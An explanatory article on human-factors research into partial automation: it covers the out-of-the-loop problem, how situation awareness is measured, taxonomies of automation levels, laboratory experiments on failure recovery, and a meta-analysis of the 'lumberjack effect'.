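# Intermediate levels of automation and the lumberjack effect

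## What does it mean to automate part of a task?

Automation means using a machine to do work that a person would otherwise do. Engineers seldom automate a whole job. An autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude while the pilots decide where to go, and automatic controllers in a refinery keep temperatures steady while operators decide when to shut a unit down. Automation is intermediate whenever the person keeps part of the task. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, want to know how dividing a task between person and machine affects the work, both while the machine functions and after it breaks down.

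A doctor looking after a patient in intensive care watches the heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, works out what is wrong, chooses a treatment and gives it. A monitor can track some of these readings and sound an alarm when one is abnormal. A diagnostic program can combine the readings and name a likely cause, such as a blood infection. Another program can recommend a drug and a dose, and an infusion pump can deliver it. If the hospital links all four and no longer requires the doctor to approve the treatment, the machines treat the patient without the doctor. The hospital can also automate only some of the steps, in any combination. For example, the doctor might diagnose the patient unaided and let a program choose the drug, or accept a program's diagnosis and then choose the drug.

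Each of these arrangements leaves the doctor with a different job. A doctor who only approves recommendations may go for weeks without working through a diagnosis from the raw readings. If the program then fails while a patient's blood pressure is falling, the doctor has to do the whole task without it.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

A person who controls a system by hand works in a loop of reading its state, acting, and seeing the result. Automation that takes over the acting puts the person outside that loop. A person who has been watching automation is less able to notice a failure and take over, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

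Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), describe two accidents in which aircrews relied on automation. In their account of a near-crash over the Pacific, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 compensated for a failing engine so well that the pilot did not notice the problem developing. When the autopilot reached its limit, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. At Detroit in 1987, the crew of an MD-80 tried to take off with the wing flaps and slats in the wrong position. The automatic warning they relied on failed to sound, so they never learned that they needed to intervene, and all but one of the people on board died. We can't tell from either accident whether a crew without the automation would have done better, which is one reason the field came to rely on simulators.

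Much of the reasoning behind the idea goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process industries. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. In nearly every automated plant, these include monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong, both of which automation makes harder.

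An operator who takes over from automation needs manual skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners overcorrect and make the output swing around the target. But physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has since only watched the process may perform like a beginner. This loss of skill matters more because operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong. The process then needs unusual handling, and the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

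To take over, an operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must step in within seconds doesn't have that time. People also acquire deeper knowledge of how the plant behaves by using that knowledge, and they lose it when they stop. The first people to monitor automated plants had learned their skills on manual ones, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have those skills.

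Monitoring is harder than it looks. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a source where little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest spending on training that person.

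This argument is based on studies of attention and on observation of plant operators. It concerns plants in which a computer runs the process and a person waits to intervene, and it leaves open how much automation is needed to cause the problem.

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris proposed several causes of the out-of-the-loop problem that later experimenters could try to separate. One is poor vigilance together with complacency. Both can lead to a missed alarm, but for different reasons. A person with poor vigilance tries to keep watching but can't, while a complacent person checks the automation too little because it has been reliable.

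Another proposed cause is a change from active to passive processing of information. A doctor who works out a diagnosis has to look for evidence, compare rival explanations and rule some out, while one who reads the program's diagnosis only has to agree or disagree. Kaber and Endsley describe the passive role as trying to follow the actions of another controller, human or computer, and argue that people in this role understand the process less well when they have to intervene.

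The remaining cause is a change in feedback. Automation often removes a signal that the manual task supplied, or replaces it with a weaker one. An anaesthetist who squeezes a breathing bag by hand can feel the lungs grow stiff. A mechanical ventilator shows a pressure reading instead, which helps only if somebody looks at it. Bainbridge had noticed a related effect, that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control, as the 747's autopilot did.

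The three causes call for different remedies. Better alarms might make up for poor vigilance, and better displays for lost feedback, but if passive processing is the main cause, the person needs to keep doing some of the thinking. Experiments to determine which cause matters most need a way to measure what a person knows about a system at a given moment.

### Situation awareness and how researchers measure it

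Endsley calls that knowledge situation awareness, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is happening in a system, level 2 is understanding what it means, and level 3 is predicting what comes next. The term covers only knowledge of the changing situation. It excludes what a doctor learned about drugs at medical school, though that learning helps the doctor build situation awareness. It also excludes decisions, since two doctors may see, understand and expect the same things and still choose different treatments because one has more experience or less appetite for risk.

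Asking people how aware they are does not work well. Endsley has argued that such ratings mostly reflect people's confidence in their own awareness, and someone who has missed a warning sign does not know they missed it. Endsley's alternative is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes a simulation and asks factual questions about its current state. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record and, for questions about meaning, with the judgement of experts. For the intensive-care doctor, a level 1 question might be "What is the patient's blood pressure now?" A level 2 question might be "Is the fall in blood pressure an expected effect of the drug, or a sign of bleeding?" A level 3 question might be "Will the patient's oxygen saturation be higher, lower or the same in five minutes?"

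Writing good questions takes work because they have to cover what the task demands. *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness (SA)* (2025) describes how researchers wrote questions for emergency nurses who decide which patients to see first. They asked only about information that changes during triage, not fixed matters such as hospital policy. They drafted 35 questions, then dropped five after a pilot and three more that expert reviewers rated insufficiently relevant, which left 27.

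A trial of trauma training in Iran, *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training for situational awareness* (2026), illustrates how the test runs in practice. The questionnaire had 17 questions, seven on perception, four on comprehension and six on projection, with each answer marked right or wrong. The simulation stopped for questions at minutes 3, 7 and 11. The trauma scenario ran for about eight minutes of the 14-minute session, so the questions and pauses took up more than a third of the time.

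That proportion explains a common objection, that the freezes disturb the performance being studied. Several research teams have compared trials with and without freezes and found that people performed no better or worse with them. Critics have also said that SAGAT tests memory, since participants answer from recall. Endsley accepts that memory is part of situation awareness and has tested how quickly it fades. Pilots answered equally well whether a question came about 20 seconds after the freeze or as much as six minutes later. Using too few questions is a more practical problem, because participants who can guess the questions will watch the readings they expect to be asked about and neglect the rest. The score also depends on which questions the experimenter chooses, so two studies that both report "situation awareness" may have used questions about quite different things.

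Many of the same experiments use the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate their workload, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Workload and awareness can change independently. For example, a doctor who only has to watch may report a low workload and know very little about the patient.

### Three ways of describing partial automation

If removing people from control causes the trouble, an obvious response is to keep them more involved. Kaber and Endsley contrast this with the usual engineering practice, which gives the computer everything it can do and leaves the person a fragmented set of tasks. Their approach considers what both the person and the computer can do, under normal conditions and after a failure, and divides each function so that the person stays involved. Bainbridge had already given reasons for caution. People who follow a computer's advice react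 more slowly than people who have worked out the sequence of actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. She also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

To test such ideas, researchers needed terms for the levels between manual control and full automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a much-used early scale that came from work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its ten levels differ mainly in who makes a decision and who has to be told about it. At level one, the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level two the computer works out the options, at level three it also suggests one, and at level four it selects one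 that the person may or may not act on. At level five the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From level seven upward the computer does the whole job. It always reports what it did at level seven, only when asked at level eight, and only when its own rules call for a report at level nine. At level ten the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

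At step five, a hospital pump waits for the doctor to press a button before it delivers a drug. At step six, it delivers the drug after a minute unless the doctor presses a button. If the doctor is distracted, the patient gets no treatment at step five and an unchecked treatment at step six. The scale captures this difference well, but it has only one dimension. Every step concerns the choice of an action and what follows from it, so the scale can't describe a machine that only watches or only diagnoses. Sheridan later remarked that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

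Endsley and Kaber instead built their levels from functions. They compared air traffic control, piloting, advanced manufacturing and the remote control of machines, and found that people in all of them pursue several goals at once, with many tasks competing for their attention and little time. The work in each also consists of four functions. Monitoring means scanning displays to perceive the state of the system, generating means formulating options or strategies for reaching the goals, selecting means deciding on one, and implementing means carrying it out. A function can belong to the person, the computer or both. The full account appeared in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), and the table follows the version Kaber and Endsley published in 1997.

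| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
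| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Under batch processing, the person makes all the decisions and the machine carries them out, as when a doctor sets a dose and a pump delivers it. Under decision support, the computer proposes treatments, and the doctor can add others before choosing one. Under a rigid system, the doctor must pick from the computer's list. Under supervisory control, the computer does everything but shares the monitoring with the doctor, who can step in. Under full automation, the doctor has no part in the process.

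Four functions with three possible owners each would give 81 combinations, so the ten levels are a selection. They are also not strictly ordered from less to more automated. From level 6 to level 7, the computer takes over generating options entirely, but selecting among them goes back to the person. From level 7 to level 8, the person regains a share in generating options but loses the choice. Whether level 8 is more automated than level 7 therefore depends on which function one thinks matters more. This is partly an advantage for experimenters. Levels 2 and 3, for instance, differ only in who carries out the action, so a difference in results points to that function.

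The description that most later work uses came a year after the full taxonomy. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, start from the point that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They sort automation by the kind of work the machine does and distinguish four stages:

- Information acquisition: the machine gathers and filters data. The bedside monitor that sounds an alarm at an abnormal reading belongs here.
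- Information analysis: the machine combines the data into an assessment, such as a diagnosis.
- Decision and action selection: the machine recommends or chooses what to do, such as which drug to give.
- Action implementation: the machine carries the action out, as the infusion pump does.

Within each stage, automation can range from low to high. A diagnostic program that lists six possible causes does less than one that names a single cause, although both work at the analysis stage. In this scheme, Sheridan and Verplank's scale is largely a finer division of the decision stage. The levels at different stages are also more or less independent, so the model can describe a doctor who accepts an automatic diagnosis and then chooses the treatment unaided. Endsley and Kaber's table distinguishes that case less clearly because it has no column for working out what the data mean, though it does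 divide the decision into generating and selecting options, which Parasuraman and colleagues keep together. Studies that use the two schemes can therefore describe the same machine differently, and a result about "decision support" in one scheme must be applied to the other with some care.

Researchers use the term degree of automation for a rough combination of stage and level. A system has a higher degree if it does more within a stage, or if it goes on to a later stage while still doing the work of the earlier ones. The monitor with an alarm has a low degree, the monitor with a diagnostic program has a higher one, and the system that also picks and delivers the drug has the highest of the three. This ranks the systems but doesn't measure how far apart they are, and it can't rank two systems when one does more at an early stage and the other does more at a late stage.

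Such an order lets us ask how two quantities change as the degree of automation rises. Routine performance is how well person and machine do together while the automation works properly. Failure recovery is how well the person performs the task after the automation stops working. The lumberjack effect is the claim that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and worsens failure recovery. The name comes from a saying about trees, that the higher they are, the farther they fall.

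## Does partial automation keep people more aware than full automation?

If passive watching puts people out of the loop, then people who still do part of a task should know more about it than people who do none of it, and should take over faster when the automation fails. Two laboratory experiments, published in 1995 and 2000, tested this prediction. Each compared five levels of automation on one task and then made the automation fail.

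### Navigating with an expert system

Endsley and Kiris reported the earlier experiment in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants worked on a simulated car navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach the kind of judgement a specialist would make. The levels differed in how much say the person had:

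- Manual control: the person decides and acts without the program.
- Decision support: the program makes a recommendation, and the person decides and acts.
- Consensual control: the program decides, but acts only if the person agrees.
- Monitored control: the program decides and acts unless the person vetoes it.
- Full automation: the program decides and acts, and the person has no say.

Consensual and monitored control are close to steps five and six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

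When the expert system failed, participants had to make the decisions themselves, and low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept, and it was greatest under full automation.

Since the level of automation affected both awareness and decision time, the experiment can't show that poor awareness caused the delay. People who have not made a decision for a while may also be slow because they are out of practice. Either explanation would be a reason to leave some decisions to the person, but a better display might restore awareness, while only practice would restore the skill.

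### Why Endsley and Kiris blamed passive processing

The awareness results helped Endsley and Kiris choose among several causes they had proposed for the out-of-the-loop problem. According to *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), they found that a passive role damages comprehension (level 2) even when people are still aware of low-level information (level 1). In a navigation task, for instance, a person might know that traffic is heavy on one road without realising that another route is now faster.

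Poor vigilance or complacency would not easily explain this pattern. Someone who has stopped checking the display should miss the readings, which would lower level 1 awareness. Lost feedback should also lower level 1 awareness, because the person never receives the signal. Passive processing, however, could leave a person with all the facts and a poor grasp of what they mean. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the lower awareness.

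Kaber and Endsley later described a person in active control as someone who plans, makes decisions, selects responses and carries them out, whereas a passive processor mainly scans sources of information. Someone can scan carefully and still never relate the readings to the goal, particularly when the recommendations look sensible.

If that is right, a requirement for human approval may not protect awareness very well. Under consensual control, the program can't act without the person's agreement, but agreeing or disagreeing is the work of a passive processor. The level of automation determines what people are allowed to do, but not how much thought they put into it. Some will work out their own answer first and compare it with the program's, and they may stay well informed. Others will only check that the program's answer looks reasonable.

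In a 2019 paper on automated driving, Merat and colleagues counted drivers as "out of the loop" only if they were not monitoring the driving. Drivers who monitored without physically controlling the car were "on the loop". In those terms, Endsley and Kiris's result means that a person can be on the loop, attending to the right information, and still lose understanding.

The argument for passive processing rests on ruling out poor vigilance in one laboratory task. A laboratory session is short compared with a night shift in a control room, so participants' vigilance had less time to decline. In a refinery where little happens for hours, poor vigilance and passive processing could both reduce awareness.

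### Inspecting plutonium containers with a robot arm

David Kaber, Emrah Onal and Endsley reported the second experiment in *Design of Automation for Telerobots* (2000). A telerobot is a robot that a person controls from a distance. Ten students each spent about 15 hours controlling a simulated robot arm that inspected containers of plutonium.

The five levels came from Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy. They included batch processing and decision support, which leave the choice of action to the person, and supervisory control and full automation, which do not.

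While the automation worked, the inspections generally took less time at higher levels of automation, and the students reported less workload. But most collisions happened at the least automated level and at full automation. Whether automation improved the work therefore depends partly on the measure. For an arm handling plutonium containers, avoiding one collision could matter much more than saving a few minutes.

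The researchers then interrupted the automation and timed how long the students took to recover. Recovery was slower after full automation than after batch processing or supervisory control, but not significantly slower than after decision support.

That order doesn't fit the passive-processing explanation well. Supervisory control leaves the person only a share of the monitoring and the ability to step in. If making decisions is what prepares people to take over, decision support should have had the clearer advantage over full automation. It did not, possibly because supervisors expect to intervene. Kaber and Endsley note that supervisory control can include choosing plans for dealing with failures and switching control between person and computer, which could serve as practice for a takeover.

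There may also be nothing to explain, since a test with ten participants can easily miss a moderate difference. The students may well have recovered faster after decision support than after full automation. The result also doesn't show that decision support was worse than supervisory control, because a significant difference in one comparison and none in another doesn't establish a difference between the two. The levels differ in several functions at once, which makes it hard to say which function helped. The ten-level experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* was better suited to separating the functions.

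The awareness results support intermediate automation less strongly than the recovery times do. Only level 3 awareness, the students' ability to predict what would come next, changed with the level of automation. It had already fallen at the intermediate levels, where it did not differ significantly from full automation. Students who kept part of the task were therefore not shown to be more aware than those who kept none, even though recovery was faster after two of the intermediate levels. Something else may have helped those students recover, or the questions may not have measured the knowledge that helped them.

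People also lost different kinds of awareness in the two experiments, comprehension in the navigation task and prediction with the robot arm. The results could both be right, since the tasks differ and steering an arm around obstacles depends on anticipating where it will go. But each experiment used its own questions, and we can't tell from either result which kind of awareness would suffer in a third task.

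A message announced each failure of the robot's automation, so the students never had to notice one themselves. Their recovery times measure only the second half of the out-of-the-loop problem, which is taking over once a person knows they need to. The pilot of the 747 had no such warning. An intermediate level of automation that helps people recover after a warning might do little for them without one.

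The case for partial automation is therefore stronger for recovery than for awareness. In both experiments, people took over more slowly after full automation than after at least some arrangements that kept them involved. Only the navigation experiment supports the claim that people who keep some control are more aware than people under full automation. In the robot experiment, automating part of the task had already made the students worse at predicting what would happen, and automating the rest made no significant further difference.

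## Which parts of a task should stay with the person?

Endsley and Kaber also tested all ten levels of their taxonomy on a simpler task than the robot arm, one that lets researchers compare one function at a time. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* is the main account of the experiment, which Kaber and Endsley also described for process engineers in 1997.

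### Ten levels and a screen of moving boxes

Thirty university students worked on a simulation based on an earlier one by Tulga and Sheridan. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of the screen, and students had to eliminate them before they got there. Students earned a reward for each box they eliminated and received a penalty for each one that reached the deadline, or "expired". A half-finished elimination earned nothing. Nobody could eliminate every box, so students needed a plan for which ones to eliminate.

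In this game, generating options means working out possible orders for eliminating the boxes, selecting means choosing one, and implementing means eliminating the boxes. When students had a part in implementing, they picked boxes one at a time. Under batch processing, they put boxes in a queue and the computer eliminated them. At higher levels of automation, the computer also proposed an order or chose one.

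Students did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random intervals, and the student had to run the game by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the simulation froze three times at random for SAGAT questions about perception, comprehension and projection. Because the questions came in separate trials, they could not disturb the measurement of recovery, but nobody measured what a student knew at the moment the automation failed.

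The experiment can separate the functions because some of the ten levels are identical except in one of them:

| Function | Levels that differ only in this function | Who performs it at each level |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Supervisory control, full automation | Both, computer |
| Generating options | Batch processing, decision support, rigid system | Person, both, computer |
| Selecting | Decision support, blended decision making, automated decision making | Person, both, computer |
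| Implementing | Action support, batch processing | Both, computer |
| Implementing | Shared control, decision support | Both, computer |

Suppose students deal with fewer boxes under decision support than under batch processing. At both levels, the person and the computer share the monitoring, the person selects an option, and the computer implements it. The levels differ only in that the computer helps generate options under decision support, so that help is the likely cause.

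Some comparisons are harder to interpret. Manual control has no close match in the table, because action support brings the computer into both monitoring and implementing, and a gain from manual control to action support could come from either. The person takes part in implementing only at levels where the person also selects, so we can't tell from the experiment whether hands-on work would help someone who had no say in what to do. With only four trials, no student could have worked at all ten levels, so a comparison between levels is at least partly a comparison between different students, with few of them at each level.

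### Help with acting and help with planning

While the automation worked, students dealt with considerably more boxes under action support and batch processing than under manual control. They also dealt with more at these two levels than at levels where the computer helped with planning too. Most of the benefit of automation in this game therefore came from having the computer carry out actions, the simplest kind of help, which left all the thinking to the student.

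In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, students performed worst when they and the computer both generated options. They dealt with fewer boxes at the four levels with joint generation than at the two automated levels where the student generated options alone. Joint generation was also significantly worse than leaving the job to the computer.

Kaber and Endsley suggest that generating options may have overloaded the students, but that can't be the whole explanation, because students who generated all the options themselves did better than those who had help. Sharing the work with the computer probably added to it. A student who already has a plan must read the computer's plan, compare the two and decide whether to switch, while the boxes keep moving. Bainbridge had cited an experiment with a similar result. A doctor already choosing between two treatments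 may also lose time when a program lists four more.

It mattered much less who made the final selection. Students dealt with about as many boxes whether the person (decision support), the computer (automated decision making) or both (blended decision making) selected, and the differences were not significant. There was also no significant difference between the rigid system and supervisory control, which differ only in who picks from the options, all generated by the computer. Once there was a sensible set of options, choosing one may have been quick, and a good choice may have been nearly as good as the best one.

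A second measure of routine performance, the number of boxes that expired, ranks the levels of automation differently. Expirations were highest under manual control and fell as the level of automation rose. They were lowest under the rigid system and automated decision making, although automated decision making was one of the levels at which joint generation reduced the number of boxes students dealt with. So the arrangement that dealt with the most boxes was not the one that let the fewest expire. In a refinery the second measure might matter more, since one neglected tank can do more harm than a slow shift.

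Kaber and Endsley credit the fall in expirations to joint planning by person and computer. That is doubtful, because their own table shows that the computer generates the options alone in the rigid system, one of the two best levels. At both of these levels, the person and computer share the monitoring and the computer carries out the actions, but the same is true of batch processing and decision support, which did not do as well. The result shows that some upper-intermediate levels helped students keep track of more boxes, but not which function was responsible.

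### Recovery was worse after people queued their actions

When the automation failed, students who had kept a part in implementation, or carrying out the actions, regained control sooner and dealt with more boxes during the manual minute. Automating implementation helped routine work more than automating any other function, but it also made recovery from a failure worse.

The harm was clearest at two levels, batch processing and automated decision making, where students queued boxes in advance. Kaber and Endsley argue that queuing let students concentrate on future boxes and ignore the present state of the system, including that the computer had stopped. Someone who programs a pump with six hours of doses and then starts planning the evening's treatments could similarly miss that the pump had stopped.

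The timing of the trials supports this attention-based explanation. Students worked manually for three minutes in every ten, so none could spend more than seven minutes of a trial away from manual control. Manual skill hardly fades in that time, so the slowdown after queuing must have had a faster-acting cause. A good candidate is that the students were thinking about a later box.

It also suggests that the harm came partly from something the taxonomy does not record. The computer also implements actions alone under decision support, blended decision making, the rigid system and supervisory control, but Kaber and Endsley single out only the two levels with queues. One machine might accept a queue of twenty actions and another only the next action. Both would count as batch processing if the person made all the decisions and the computer carried them out, but the person would attend to different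 things when using each one.

In the robot-arm study, unlike the box game, students recovered faster after batch processing than after full automation. A message announced each failure of the arm, so even a student who was thinking several steps ahead would have learned at once that it had stopped. That would have removed the main disadvantage of queuing. If this explains the difference, a good alarm might make queuing safe. A late start may also explain part of the lower output in the box game, since a student who takes ten seconds to notice a failure has only fifty seconds left to eliminate boxes by hand.

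Staying involved in implementing may help only in this kind of task. When the automation failed, students had to eliminate boxes by hand, and those who had been helping to eliminate them were already doing much of that work. A doctor whose diagnostic program fails has to make a diagnosis, and adjusting an infusion pump by hand would be little preparation for that. The result fits the idea that people should keep practising whatever they would have to take over, which in some jobs will be a decision rather than an action.

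### Students understood more when the computer helped to choose

Students understood the game better at the levels where the computer shared or took over selection (blended decision making, automated decision making, supervisory control and full automation) than at the other levels, including manual control. If passive processing damages understanding, the students who chose for themselves should have understood the game best.

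The difference appeared only in answers to comprehension questions (level 2 awareness), specifically about which boxes had priority and how far work on them had progressed. Perception and projection did not differ significantly between levels of automation. Full automation was associated with better comprehension than manual control in this experiment, whereas it had reduced comprehension in the navigation experiment.

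Kaber and Endsley attribute the result to task load. Students who had to monitor the screen, generate options and select among them had little time left to take in the boxes. When the computer handled selection, they could look at the whole screen. Their workload was also lower, which supports this explanation. Keeping students in the loop in this game kept them busy, which can make people lose track of the overall situation.

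But if students had lacked time to take in the boxes, their perception scores should have suffered too, and those scores did not differ significantly. Perhaps students had time to see the boxes but not enough to work out what they meant. Load would still be the cause, but at a later step than the one Kaber and Endsley name. The perception questions may also have been too easy or too few to reveal a difference.

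The pace of the work may explain why the two experiments had conflicting results. In the box game something always needed doing, so taking a job away from the student freed time for thinking. In a slower task, the same change might take away the only reason to think. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so this is a guess.

Automated decision making was among the best levels for comprehension, but it was also among the worst for taking over. A student could know which boxes were urgent while the automation worked and still be slow to act when it stopped. In studies that measure only awareness, a gain in awareness may not mean that people will do better when they have to step in.

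### Adding a second task

Students in the box game had nothing else to do, so they could put any attention the automation freed back into the boxes. At work, people usually give that attention to another job. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) gave participants a second task, monitoring a gauge, while they worked on a control task like the earlier one.

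The experiment also varied how much of the time the automation was on. Participants alternated between working by hand and using the automation, which was on for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the task time. This alternation is a form of adaptive automation, in which control passes back and forth between person and machine, usually to keep the person's workload manageable. The researchers compared these schedules with fully manual and fully automated control.

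Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, appears to report the same experiment. It had 30 participants and used five of the ten levels: batch processing, shared control, blended decision making, supervisory control and full automation.

The level of automation largely determined how well people did on the main task and how aware they were of it. The share of time the automation was on had little effect on either, but it largely determined how much workload people reported and how well they monitored the gauge. They monitored it better when the main task was automated for more of the time. People seem to have used their freed attention for this second task, and it did little for their awareness of the main one.

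Batch processing again gave the best performance on the main task. This is the most consistent finding across the two experiments, and it held even when people had a gauge to watch. Both experiments came from the same researchers and used similar simulations, though, so the finding is less certain to hold in other kinds of work.

In the second experiment, awareness was higher at the intermediate levels, but people at those levels did not perform better or report less workload. This fits poorly with the explanation of the earlier result, that awareness improves because people have less to do. If that were the reason, workload should also have been lower, as it was in the box game. Either a different process raised awareness in the second experiment, or the workload ratings missed a reduction large enough to matter.

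The usual argument for intermediate automation is that it keeps people more aware, which should help them perform better. This experiment also fits poorly with that argument, because higher awareness brought no such benefit while the automation worked. Awareness might still have helped after a failure, but the experiment measured performance, awareness and workload as control switched between the person and the automation on a schedule, and did not test recovery from an unexpected failure. A scheduled return to manual control differs from a failure because a person who works by hand for part of every session gets regular practice and may come to expect the change.

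Batch processing was the level of automation with the best performance overall, and keeping the automation on throughout was the best schedule overall, but batch processing did not perform best when it was on throughout. The effect of the level depends on the schedule, so a designer can't predict how the two will work together by testing each separately.

### Why "intermediate" is not one condition

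In the box game, different functions affected different outcomes. Implementing mattered most for the number of boxes students dealt with and for recovery. Generating options mattered for routine output, mainly because output fell when the person and the computer shared that function. Selecting made little difference to output but clearly affected understanding and workload. The results provide almost no evidence about monitoring, because only one pair of levels differs in monitoring alone.

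An intermediate level can therefore be good for one outcome and bad for another, depending on which functions the person keeps. Four of the levels between manual control and full automation produced four different combinations:

| Level | Boxes dealt with | Recovery after a failure | Understanding of priorities and progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action support | More | Better | Worse |
| Batch processing | More | Worse | Worse |
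| Shared control | Fewer | Better | Worse |
| Automated decision making | Fewer | Worse | Better |

The entries compare automated levels with one another and simplify results from small groups, but no row is best in every column. Action support comes closest to suiting a designer who cares about output and recovery, because students completed a lot of work with it and remained ready to take over. A designer who worries more about people losing track of priorities might prefer to let the computer choose, but would then need another way to prepare them for a failure.

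Neighbouring levels can differ as much as distant ones. Action support and batch processing, for instance, have opposite effects on recovery. Shared control and blended decision making, which lie in the middle of the five levels in the 2004 experiment, had opposite effects on understanding in the box game. Averaging the two to get a single effect of intermediate automation would hide that difference.

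Many experiments can test only a few levels of automation. An experiment with one level between manual control and full automation may find that intermediate automation helps recovery if that level is action support, but harms it if that level is batch processing with a long queue.

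## Does more automation make failures harder to recover from?

The effects of automation depend so much on which functions a person keeps that no single experiment can establish a general rule. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey looked for one in a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, published in *Human Factors*. It covers 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. These include the navigation task, the robot arm and both box-game experiments.

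Onnasch and colleagues also proposed the name "lumberjack effect" for what they called the conventional wisdom about automation. In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) explained the image by comparing working automation to a standing tree and its failure to the tree's fall.

The lumberjack image can mean that performance drops further when more advanced automation fails, or that it ends up lower after the failure. Suppose doctors make the right diagnosis 85 percent of the time with a simple program, 95 percent with an advanced one, and 80 percent when either program fails. Accuracy falls 15 points when the advanced program fails and only 5 when the simple one does, but the doctors do equally well after either failure. More automation makes recovery harder only if the doctors who used the advanced program do worse on their own, say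 70 percent. The lumberjack effect, as researchers usually define it, includes this stronger claim, so the meta-analysis has to show that performance after a failure gets worse with more automation, not just that the gap between routine and failure performance grows.

### Ranking the systems

There is no unit for measuring automation, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems within each experiment. Manual control always got rank 0, and they ranked the automated systems by three rules. Other things being equal, a system counts as more automated if it has a higher level of automation within a stage, or if it automates a later stage. It follows that a system with higher levels at more stages also counts as more automated.

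The rules still can't rank two systems when one has a higher level of automation and the other automates a later stage, because nobody knows how much help with diagnosis is worth a given amount of help with treatment. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that none of the 18 experiments contained such a pair.

The ten-level box game seems to be an exception. Under batch processing, the computer does more of the implementing than under shared control, but less of the work of generating options. Any ranking of all ten levels must put one above the other, but the rules don't support either order. The ranking is much less open to dispute in experiments that compared two or three versions of one decision aid.

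### Turning results into a correlation

The experiments' measures ranged from the time needed to find a fault to the accuracy of military decisions. Onnasch and colleagues sorted them into six outcomes. Four were performance on the main task and on a second task, each measured while the automation worked and after it broke down. Performance on the second task indicates how much attention people had to spare. The other two outcomes were the workload people reported and their situation awareness.

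Onnasch and colleagues used "failure recovery" only for cases in which the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. They counted following the automation's wrong advice as evidence of poor situation awareness. A doctor whose diagnostic program crashed would therefore contribute to the recovery results, while a doctor who treated a patient for the wrong disease on the program's advice would contribute to the awareness results. The recovery results mostly measure how well people do the task by hand, and much less how well they notice that something is wrong.

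Onnasch and colleagues then ranked the conditions in each experiment by their results. Conditions that differed significantly got different ranks, and those that did not shared the average of the ranks they would have occupied. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people do significantly better at the highest degree than at the other two, which do not differ significantly. The two lower degrees each get an outcome rank of 1.5, and the highest gets 3.

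Kendall's tau, written τ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if they match completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it for this example, compare the conditions two at a time:

- Degrees 1 and 2 have the same outcome rank, so this pair is a tie.
- Degree 3 has a better outcome than degree 1, so the rankings agree.
- Degree 3 has a better outcome than degree 2, so the rankings agree again.

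The numerator is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, which is 2 − 0 = 2. The degrees have three untied pairs and the outcomes have two, and the denominator is the square root of the product of these counts, √(3 × 2) = √6. So τ = 2/√6 = 0.816, a value that appears several times in the published table. If people had done worse at the highest degree instead, τ would be −0.816.

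If no two conditions differ significantly, every pair is a tie and the formula divides by zero. Onnasch and colleagues evidently entered 0 in such cases. An experiment with only two conditions can therefore score only −1, 0 or +1, whatever the size of the difference between them.

The analysis used ranks for two reasons. Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is, so a conventional meta-analysis would have had to leave out many experiments. The test statistics they did report show whether several conditions differ, but not whether results rise or fall as automation increases.

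### What the experiments show on average

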